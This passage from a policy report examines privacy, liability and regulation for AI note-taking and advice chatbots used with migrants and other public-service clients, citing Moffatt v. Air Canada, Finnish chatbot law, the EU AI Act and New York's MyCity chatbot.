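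| Recording | The adviser's device, the supplier's servers | The supplier's staff, or police with a legal order |
| Transcript and draft summary | The supplier's servers, sometimes those of a separate AI company | Staff at either company, or an attacker |
| Final note | The organisation's case system | Colleagues, partner agencies, courts |
| Chat history | The client's phone | Relatives, an employer, or officials who search the phone |
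| Backups | Any of these companies' or organisations' systems | The same people, even after somebody deletes the original |

The Home Office's tool, for example, runs OpenAI's model through a Microsoft cloud service, so it depends on both companies. A small charity that buys a note-taking app may depend on as many companies without knowing it.

Some services also collect more personal data than they need. A legal commentary on Mondaq describes a chatbot for carers, apparently used by British central government and many councils, that asked for the sick relative's name and medical conditions. It wasn't clear why the provider needed these details, and the provider's privacy notice gave no proper legal basis for handling such sensitive data. A migrant who asks a chatbot about benefits for her disabled son shouldn't have to give his name to learn the rules.

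### Why clients keep silent

A leaked note would embarrass most people, but a client without secure status may fear that it will lead to her detention or removal. The student who worried that immigration police might read what she typed to a chatbot had a visa, and somebody without one has more to lose.

Dutta and Jensen (2026), in *Security at the Border?*, report on three months of fieldwork at a British charity in 2024, including interviews with six refugees and asylum seekers and six people who worked there. Border screening had made the refugees and asylum seekers feel like a "suspect by default", and some still felt insecure after they received legal status. On the charity's advice, the researcher took notes by hand instead of recording the interviews. Many participants were more comfortable when a caseworker they knew sat with them. Their trust in that caseworker may not extend to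 a recording device.

British policy gives clients reasons to be careful. Since the 2010s, landlords, employers, banks and health staff have had to check people's immigration status, so someone who seems to offer a service may also be carrying out a check. The immigration authorities are also using more AI. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) describes systems that estimate asylum seekers' ages and prioritise immigration cases, and UA.News mentions systems that examine new arrivals' phones. A charity's notes are separate from these government systems, but a client may have no way of knowing that.

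Dutta and Jensen cite earlier research in which undocumented migrants protected themselves by disclosing only part of their situation, using accounts under other names and switching between channels. Some people who had fled persecution by their government avoided mobile phones altogether. These precautions make sense, but they leave an adviser with incomplete information. If a client doesn't mention that her permit has expired, the adviser may give her advice that applies only to people with a valid permit.

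A record can also be misleading because of what the client left out. A client who says nothing about an assault while the recorder is on may tell her lawyer about it six months later. The first note then makes it look as though she has added the assault to her story. An adviser can reduce this risk by writing in the note that the conversation was a first meeting and did not cover everything.

Recording can also silence people who have no immigration problem. British social workers described children who disliked having a recorder in the room after police had recorded them in interviews. Some of the social workers said they wouldn't use recording tools with clients who have paranoia or schizophrenia. A refugee who was interrogated by police in another country may react the same way.

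### Letting clients correct the note

The client is the best person to find an error in a note about her, so she should hear the note in her own language before she leaves. This needn't take long if the adviser concentrates on names, dates, numbers and what the client herself saw. In the example of the police visits, an open question such as "Where were you each time?" would probably have been enough to reveal the error.

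The software could make this easier by linking every sentence of the summary to the relevant passage in the transcript, which the Home Office's tool did not do in the pilot. Its instructions could also require it to keep expressions such as "I think" and "my mother told me". An adviser should still test whether the model follows these instructions, for example with ten invented conversations that each contain one important qualification.

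Most clients should also get a copy, or at least be able to ask for one later. A client whose husband reads her papers may be safer if the service keeps the copy for her. When a client corrects something, the adviser should add the correction with its date and send it to everyone who received the old version.

### Shorter storage and local processing

Deleting recordings quickly leaves less to leak or hand over, but it also destroys the best evidence if somebody later disputes the note. A reasonable compromise is to keep the recording until the client has confirmed the note, then delete it along with the draft and the supplier's copies. A client who is about to appeal may want to keep the recording herself. An organisation that promises deletion has to find out how long backups last, since a client will take "deleted" to mean that no copy exists.

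Local processing keeps the conversation on computers that the organisation controls, so no outside AI company receives the text. Moon and colleagues chose models that can run this way because child welfare notes are so sensitive. However, the organisation has to maintain the system and protect it from attack, and a model small enough for its computers may make more mistakes. A court can also still order the organisation to hand over a client's files, or a manager can agree to share them.

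### Keeping advice apart from enforcement

Migrants' protection from immigration enforcement depends mainly on what the organisation records and who it allows to see those records. An adviser helping with a school application may not need to write down a parent's immigration status. If she does, she can store it in a system that immigration officers can't search, and the organisation can require a legal order before giving them any records. This is easier for an independent charity than for a city, whose departments often share databases, and hardest for an immigration agency that also runs an advice chatbot.

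Before the recording starts, the organisation should tell clients when it would have to hand over information. A client who knows this can decide what to say, or ask a general question without giving her name.

The client also needs to be able to refuse a recording. Clients of a charity may depend on it for food and legal help, and they may agree to be recorded because they fear losing both. The researcher at the British charity told people that refusing an interview would not affect the support they received. An adviser can say the same about recording, and take notes by hand if the client refuses. This loses some of the time the software would have saved, so a service that offers the choice has to allow for longer appointments.

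## Who is responsible for wrong advice

Suppose a woman receives a refusal from an immigration agency on 2 March. The letter gives her 14 days to appeal, so her last day is 16 March. She can't read the letter, so she writes to a charity, where a chatbot drafts a reply telling her she has 30 days. An adviser approves the draft and sends it. She appeals on 24 March, and the tribunal rejects her appeal because it is eight days late.

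Several people and organisations could have prevented this. The table lists what each could reasonably have done and what would show whether they did it. The law doesn't impose all of these duties in every country.

| Party | What they owed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Client | To give the facts and papers she had | Her messages and attachments |
| Adviser | To compare the deadline with the letter, or ask for the letter | The draft, his edits and the time he spent on it |
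| Charity | To test the chatbot, leave time for checking and correct mistakes | Test results, workload figures, instructions to staff |
| Immigration agency | To explain the deadline and the appeal route clearly | The letter and proof of when it arrived |
| Supplier | To report known faults and changes to the software | The contract, fault reports and version history |

Small changes in the facts change who is to blame. If she attached the letter, the adviser could have found the right deadline in seconds. If she wrote only that the agency had refused her, he had nothing to check the draft against and should have asked for the letter. If his manager expected him to approve 20 drafts an hour, the charity bears much of the blame. And if the supplier had replaced the language model the night before without telling anyone, the charity's tests no longer applied to the chatbot it was using.

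The charity and the supplier hold most of this evidence. The client may have only the reply, and she may not have even that if it came in a chat window she has since closed.

### Restoring the right to appeal

The client needs the tribunal to hear her appeal. Many legal systems allow a late appeal if the person had a good reason, though the conditions vary and wrong advice doesn't always count. The charity can't extend the deadline, but it can help her prove why she missed it. On the day it discovers the mistake, it should help her ask the tribunal to accept the late appeal, attach the reply she relied on, and confirm in writing that the error was its own. If the agency could remove her from the country in the meantime, she also needs someone to ask for a delay to the removal.

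A written admission from the charity helps her appeal, but she could also use it to claim damages from the charity. The charity should therefore decide before anything goes wrong that it will confirm its mistakes and refer her to an independent lawyer.

Compensation is a poor substitute for the chance to stay. If three in ten similar appeals succeed, the mistake took away a 30 per cent chance of staying, and a court would have to value that chance in money. Even a generous sum wouldn't let her work, live with her family or remain safe from the danger she fled. It might also arrive years later, when she is no longer in the country.

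### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In the best-known ruling on a chatbot's wrong answer, money could make up for the harm. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket date, but linked to a page that ruled this out. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied within days, but Air Canada refused the refund.

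Moffatt took the airline to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false or misleading information. It required Moffatt to prove five things:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
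- Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
- This caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers found that this treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. A company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. Rivers also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. The airline had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

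The ruling has less legal weight than its fame suggests. In a message to a mailing list of private-law scholars, Hedley calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The lawyer Barry Sookman regards it as a small step from earlier law on people's liability for pre-programmed tools (Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*).

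The ruling also leaves disclaimers largely untested. Air Canada relied on contract terms but didn't give the tribunal a copy, so Rivers never had to decide whether the terms protected the airline. In the same email discussion, Low (2024) asks what the terms were and whether they would have been enforceable against a consumer.

Rivers derived the duty of care from the commercial relationship between a service provider and a consumer, which is the main limit on applying that reasoning to public bodies. An asylum seeker who asks an agency's chatbot about an appeal isn't buying anything, so a court would need another reason to find that the agency owed her a duty.

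Moffatt's case was also unusually easy to prove. Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer, an airline employee had admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words", and the loss was the difference between two fares. A client who remembers a conversation in Somali but has no record of it has a much weaker case.

### When a public authority gives wrong advice

Public authorities can be in a different position, as Finnish law shows. The Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi digitaalisten palvelujen tarjoamisesta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2026), which proposed new rules for official chatbots in June, also describes the existing law on wrong advice. Under that law, public bodies are liable for harm that their staff cause through mistakes or neglect. But when they exercise public power, they don't have to pay if they met the standard that one could reasonably expect for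 the task. The drafters of the original law considered this limit especially important for advice.

The other obstacle is that Finnish law compensates purely financial loss, unconnected to an injury or damaged property, only if it arose from the exercise of public power or there are especially weighty reasons. Courts have generally held that advice isn't an exercise of public power, although some rulings support the opposite view. A client who loses three months of benefits because of a wrong answer may therefore get no compensation.

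In 2023 a working group proposed making public bodies liable for financial loss caused by false information. The government left this out of the chatbot bill, arguing that any change should apply to advice in general.

A client might do better relying on the principle of legitimate expectations, which requires authorities to protect expectations that people have good legal grounds to hold. Finnish courts have accepted that wrong advice can create such an expectation, but the advice must be lawful and the client must have acted in good faith. Wrong advice about a deadline is hard to reconcile with the first condition, because the law sets a different deadline.

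The government says that an invented reply that clearly contradicts the law does not protect a client who relies on it. It acknowledges that a client couldn't reasonably be expected to recognise subtler inventions as unlawful. An invented appeal period of thirty days, for example, looks ordinary, but the bill doesn't settle whether a client who relied on it could still appeal.

The government rejects one defence that agencies might use, that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. In its view, clients are entitled to expect correct advice from an authority whatever technology it uses. This weakens the case for disclaimers such as Erin's, at least in Finland, but it doesn't help a client who got the wrong answer from a charity or a general chatbot.

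### Finland's rules for official chatbots

Finland has had specific rules for such chatbots since 1 May 2023, when an amendment to its act on digital services took effect (Finlex, *Laki digitaalisten palvelujen tarjoamisesta annetun lain muuttamisesta*, 2023). The bill of June 2026 would replace most of the amendment.

| | Law since May 2023 | Bill of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | The authority checks the content in advance | The authority assesses the risk of errors in advance and monitors the answers |
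| Disclosure | The client learns that software is answering | The same |
| Access to a person | The client can continue with a person at the authority | The authority must offer a way to get advice from a person |
| Saving the conversation | The client can save it | The same |
| Discrimination | No specific rule for chatbots | The authority assesses possible discriminatory effects in advance |
| Responsibility | A named person monitors quality | Named people are responsible for carrying out the duties |

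The current law excludes most generative AI, because nobody can check an answer before the model has written it. It suits chatbots with prewritten answers, such as Kamu. The law gave existing chatbots 18 months to comply, a period that ended on 1 November 2024, the day after Kamu closed. The timing alone doesn't show that the law contributed to the closure.

The bill would allow a language model to write answers from an authority's own documents. If the authority discovered an error that could endanger a client's rights, it would have to act without delay. The government wants the bill in force on 1 January 2027 or soon after. Chatbots already in use would stay under the old rules until the authority made more than minor changes to them.

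The right to reach a person doesn't guarantee help in time. The Finnish Government explains that an authority wouldn't have to provide a live chat or an immediate reply. A client who leaves the chatbot would use the same phone lines and offices as everyone else, with the same queues and opening hours. If she has two days left to appeal, an appointment next week would be too late.

The act also covers only services that authorities offer to the public, not internal tools. It therefore wouldn't apply to an assistant that only advisers can see, such as the one Espoo is piloting. Yet an adviser who repeats that assistant's mistake can cause the same harm as a public chatbot.

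### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter duties for systems it classes as high-risk. An annex lists the areas concerned, including migration and access to essential public benefits. It covers, for example, AI that helps an authority examine an asylum or residence permit application, or assess whether someone qualifies for a benefit. If an EU country used AI to summarise asylum interviews, as the British Home Office does, the system would probably fall within the migration area.

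A chatbot that only informs people may not be high-risk under the EU AI Act. Annex III classifies systems by what they do, so answering questions about residence permits doesn't in itself make a chatbot high-risk. The annex's migration entry also covers only systems used by public authorities or on their behalf, which excludes an independent charity's chatbot.

The act exempts a system in a listed area if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. A system that profiles people is never exempt.

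The Finnish Government thinks that advice may qualify for the exemption, depending on its subject, level of detail, and what the authority does with the information it collects. A chatbot that explains how to book an appointment would be a good candidate, but not one that asks a client about her escape route and stores the answers for the official who will decide her claim. Exempt systems must still appear in the EU's database, although Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* reports that the 2026 amendments reduced the information their providers must supply.

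This classification depends on how the system affects official decisions, so it can miss the harm in the example at the start. The chatbot did not influence the agency or the tribunal. It gave a client the wrong date, and she lost her appeal before any official considered it.

For high-risk systems, three articles matter most to an advice service:

- Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and reject or override its output.
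- Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority, and make sure that the data they enter are relevant.
- Article 27 requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to assess the effects on people's rights before they start. They must identify who could suffer harm and plan what to do if it happens.

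These duties cover the conditions for good oversight, but a reviewer who can override a wrong draft still has to notice that it is wrong. A city that commissions a chatbot and runs it under its own name can also count as its provider, and then has the design duties too.

Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk. It requires developers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. According to the Finnish Government, draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 suggest that authorities' advice chatbots could probably never use this exception.

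However, this rule applies to systems that interact directly with people. The woman in the example received her answer from an adviser, so the rule would probably not have entitled her to know that software had drafted it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems in migration and benefits from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the delay doesn't extend to the rule on telling people they are talking to AI.

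That rule has applied since 2 August 2026. Demokraatti's *EU sääntelee jatkossa myös poliitikkojen tuottamaa tekoälysisältöä* (2026) reports that companies can be fined up to 15 million euros, or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, for breaches. The Finnish regulator, Traficom, intends to advise organisations first and let them correct their practice. A fine might prevent further mistakes, but it wouldn't reopen an appeal for someone who had already been wrongly advised.

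### Who may give immigration advice

Some countries regulate the person who gives the advice. In the United Kingdom, the Immigration and Asylum Act 1999 reserves immigration advice for qualified people, such as solicitors and advisers registered with the Immigration Advice Authority. Giving it without being qualified can be an offence.

The act defines immigration advice as advice about a particular individual, given by someone who knows it concerns that individual. A web page about appeal periods doesn't meet this definition. A chatbot that takes a client's permit type and letter date and replies "You have until 1 April" is much closer to it, but no person knows the client has received this answer. The definition dates from 1999, so it is unclear how it applies to a chatbot that no adviser supervises.

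With Caddy, this question doesn't arise because a supervisor approves the advice. In the example, the adviser who approved the draft would be the one giving the advice and would need to be qualified. The client could complain to the adviser's regulator, which might lead to better supervision but couldn't restore her appeal.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City's chatbot gave unlawful advice, and the main response was disclaimers and public criticism. The city launched the chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners understand local rules. Reporters from two non-profit newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it in 2024. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. It also told businesses they could refuse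 cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and failed to give the correct minimum wage.

New York City had known about the legal risk. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) quotes Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, as saying of the Air Canada case, "That can't happen to government." He was worried about losing people's trust even once.

After the reports, the city kept the chatbot online, improved some answers and limited the questions it would take. It added a warning not to use the answers as legal or professional advice, although the chatbot was meant to explain the law to businesses. Visitors later had to accept the chatbot's limitations before asking a question. The computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich called the decision to keep it running "reckless and irresponsible" in NYU's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

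The chatbot stayed up for almost two more years. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and suggested cutting it to save money, putting its cost at about half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down and left a notice on its page that the "beta test has ended", directing visitors to the city's main website.

The chatbot was a small part of a digital project also called MyCity. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found that the city had managed the project poorly and spent $100 million on it. The city remained interested in AI after the chatbot was removed. In July 2026, City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* described pressure on the mayor both to use more AI and to restrict it.

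The warning on the MyCity chatbot was addressed to its users, but many of the people the chatbot could harm never used it. A landlord who followed its wrong answer about housing vouchers might turn away a tenant who had one. The tenant would never have accepted the disclaimer, and would have no screenshot of the answer and no reason to suspect that a chatbot was involved. The closing notice doesn't mention the wrong answers, so a landlord who had relied on one wouldn't learn from the notice that he was breaking the law.

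### The adviser as the person who takes the blame

When a person approves an AI draft that contains a mistake, the organisation's records show that person's name next to the mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the person closest to the accident can absorb the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

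The adviser in the example fits this description if he had a queue of drafts and no letter. The experiment with caseworkers in Los Angeles suggests he was unlikely to catch the mistake from memory. Disciplining him would give the charity someone to blame, but the next adviser would face the same queue and the same chatbot.

Clients may suffer if no particular person is responsible. The charity can blame the supplier, the supplier can point to its terms of use, and the client has nobody to call. The Finnish Government argues that it is usually clear who made a human mistake, while automated advice results from the work of several people. Its bill would therefore require authorities to name the people who test, introduce and monitor a chatbot. Those people could face criminal liability for neglecting these duties, and the bill would extend this liability to public employees who aren't officials.

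This addresses part of Elish's concern, because it places responsibility on people who can influence the system before a client uses it. But it could simply make a different official the crumple zone. A small town might name one official to answer for a language model that she didn't choose and can't inspect. In comments on the draft bill, the city of Turku called the bill's approach to liability harsh and wanted the supplier to share responsibility for quality. Aalto University found it unclear which jobs the extended liability would cover.

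Making a named official responsible for a chatbot's advice protects clients only if that official can act when the advice is wrong. The official needs the power to switch off the chatbot, access to its records and enough time for the work. Clients also need a named contact who must get mistakes corrected, even if someone else was at fault.

Individuals should be blamed only for what they could have seen and done something about. An adviser who had the letter on his screen and ten minutes to read it could have avoided the mistake. If he had neither, the charity should look first at whoever set up the work that way. Finnish damages law makes a similar distinction by not requiring officials to pay for harm caused by slight negligence.

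### Controls that shift the risk to clients

Clients can also end up responsible for mistakes they couldn't have caught. According to Aalto University, Trust-M researchers Aaro Tupasela and Sanna Wong-Toropainen of the University of Helsinki concluded that tools meant to give users control often shift responsibility and risk from service providers to individuals. They argue that trust in digital services requires clearly defined responsibilities and rules.

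The button that MyCity's visitors had to click, for example, appeared to offer a choice, but someone who needed an answer that evening could only accept or leave. Clicking it also gave the city a way to argue that users had known the risk.

Even the Finnish right to save a conversation has this effect if the authority relies on it too much. The right is valuable, since a screenshot won Moffatt's case. But a client who uses a library computer may be unable to keep a copy, and a client whose husband reads her phone may be afraid to keep one. The bill leaves the authority's own record-keeping to other laws. If the authority expects only clients to keep the conversation, those in the weakest position will be the first to lose their evidence.

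Some controls help clients. If a chatbot shows the date it took from a letter and asks the client to correct any error, she can use what she knows to prevent a mistake. Asking her to confirm that she has "verified the legal information" only makes her responsible for a check she can't do.

Suppliers may also try to shift risk. The commentary on Mondaq about a chatbot for British carers describes a prominent paragraph in the supplier's privacy notice that disclaimed all responsibility for the chatbot's advice. The commentary urges officials to learn more before buying such systems. A public body that accepts such a term may have no claim against the supplier when a client complains. Under the Finnish bill, authorities could hire companies for the technical work but would keep their own duties regarding the advice.

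### Records, complaints and corrections

To find out what happened in the example, an investigator would have to reconstruct the answer of 2 March as the adviser saw it. Running the same question through the chatbot again in May wouldn't do this, because the supplier may have changed the model and the charity may have updated its documents. For each answer, the service therefore needs to keep:

- the client's question in her own words, with any translation or transcript
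- the facts the software assumed, such as the date of the letter
- the version of the model and its instructions
- the passages it used, as they stood that day
- the draft, the adviser's changes and the final answer
- the times at which the adviser opened and approved the draft

A web link can't replace a saved passage, because the page may have changed. If an adviser approved a draft eight seconds after opening it, that suggests they didn't check it, but the investigator should also look at how many drafts were waiting.

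These records are as sensitive as session notes, but deleting them all after 30 days would be too soon for someone who learns of the mistake from a tribunal two months later. The service could keep records about appeals and refusals longer than those about opening hours.

A complaints route matters more for advice than for official decisions because, as the Finnish Government points out, a person who gets automated advice doesn't have the same legal remedies as someone who receives a decision. She can appeal against a refusal, but usually not against a chatbot's answer. She should be able to complain in her own language, by voice if she can't write, and without creating an account. A standard reply time of four weeks is too slow when she has 14 days to appeal, so complaints about deadlines should go to someone who can act the same day. The confirmation of her complaint should explain that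 complaining doesn't stop the appeal period.

One complaint can reveal a mistake that affects many people. A chatbot can repeat an error to everyone who asks, whereas an adviser who misremembers a rule misleads only his own clients. Suppose an outdated page stays in the chatbot's documents for ten days before someone notices, and the chatbot uses it in 30 answers a day. By then, 300 clients may have wrong advice. If they have 14 days to appeal and asked on the day their letters arrived, those who asked on the first day have only four days left.

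Correcting the page protects future clients but does not help these 300 clients. The service has to search its records for every answer that used the page and tell each affected client what was wrong and what to do now, starting with those whose deadlines are closest. If a deadline has already passed, the service should offer help with a late appeal and written confirmation of the error.

The service can tell clients about a correction only if it can reach them, and many have good reasons not to leave a name or phone number. The chatbot could give each of these clients a reference number to enter later on a public page to see whether the service had corrected their answer. They would have to remember to look, so the chatbot should still offer to message any client who considers it safe to receive one.
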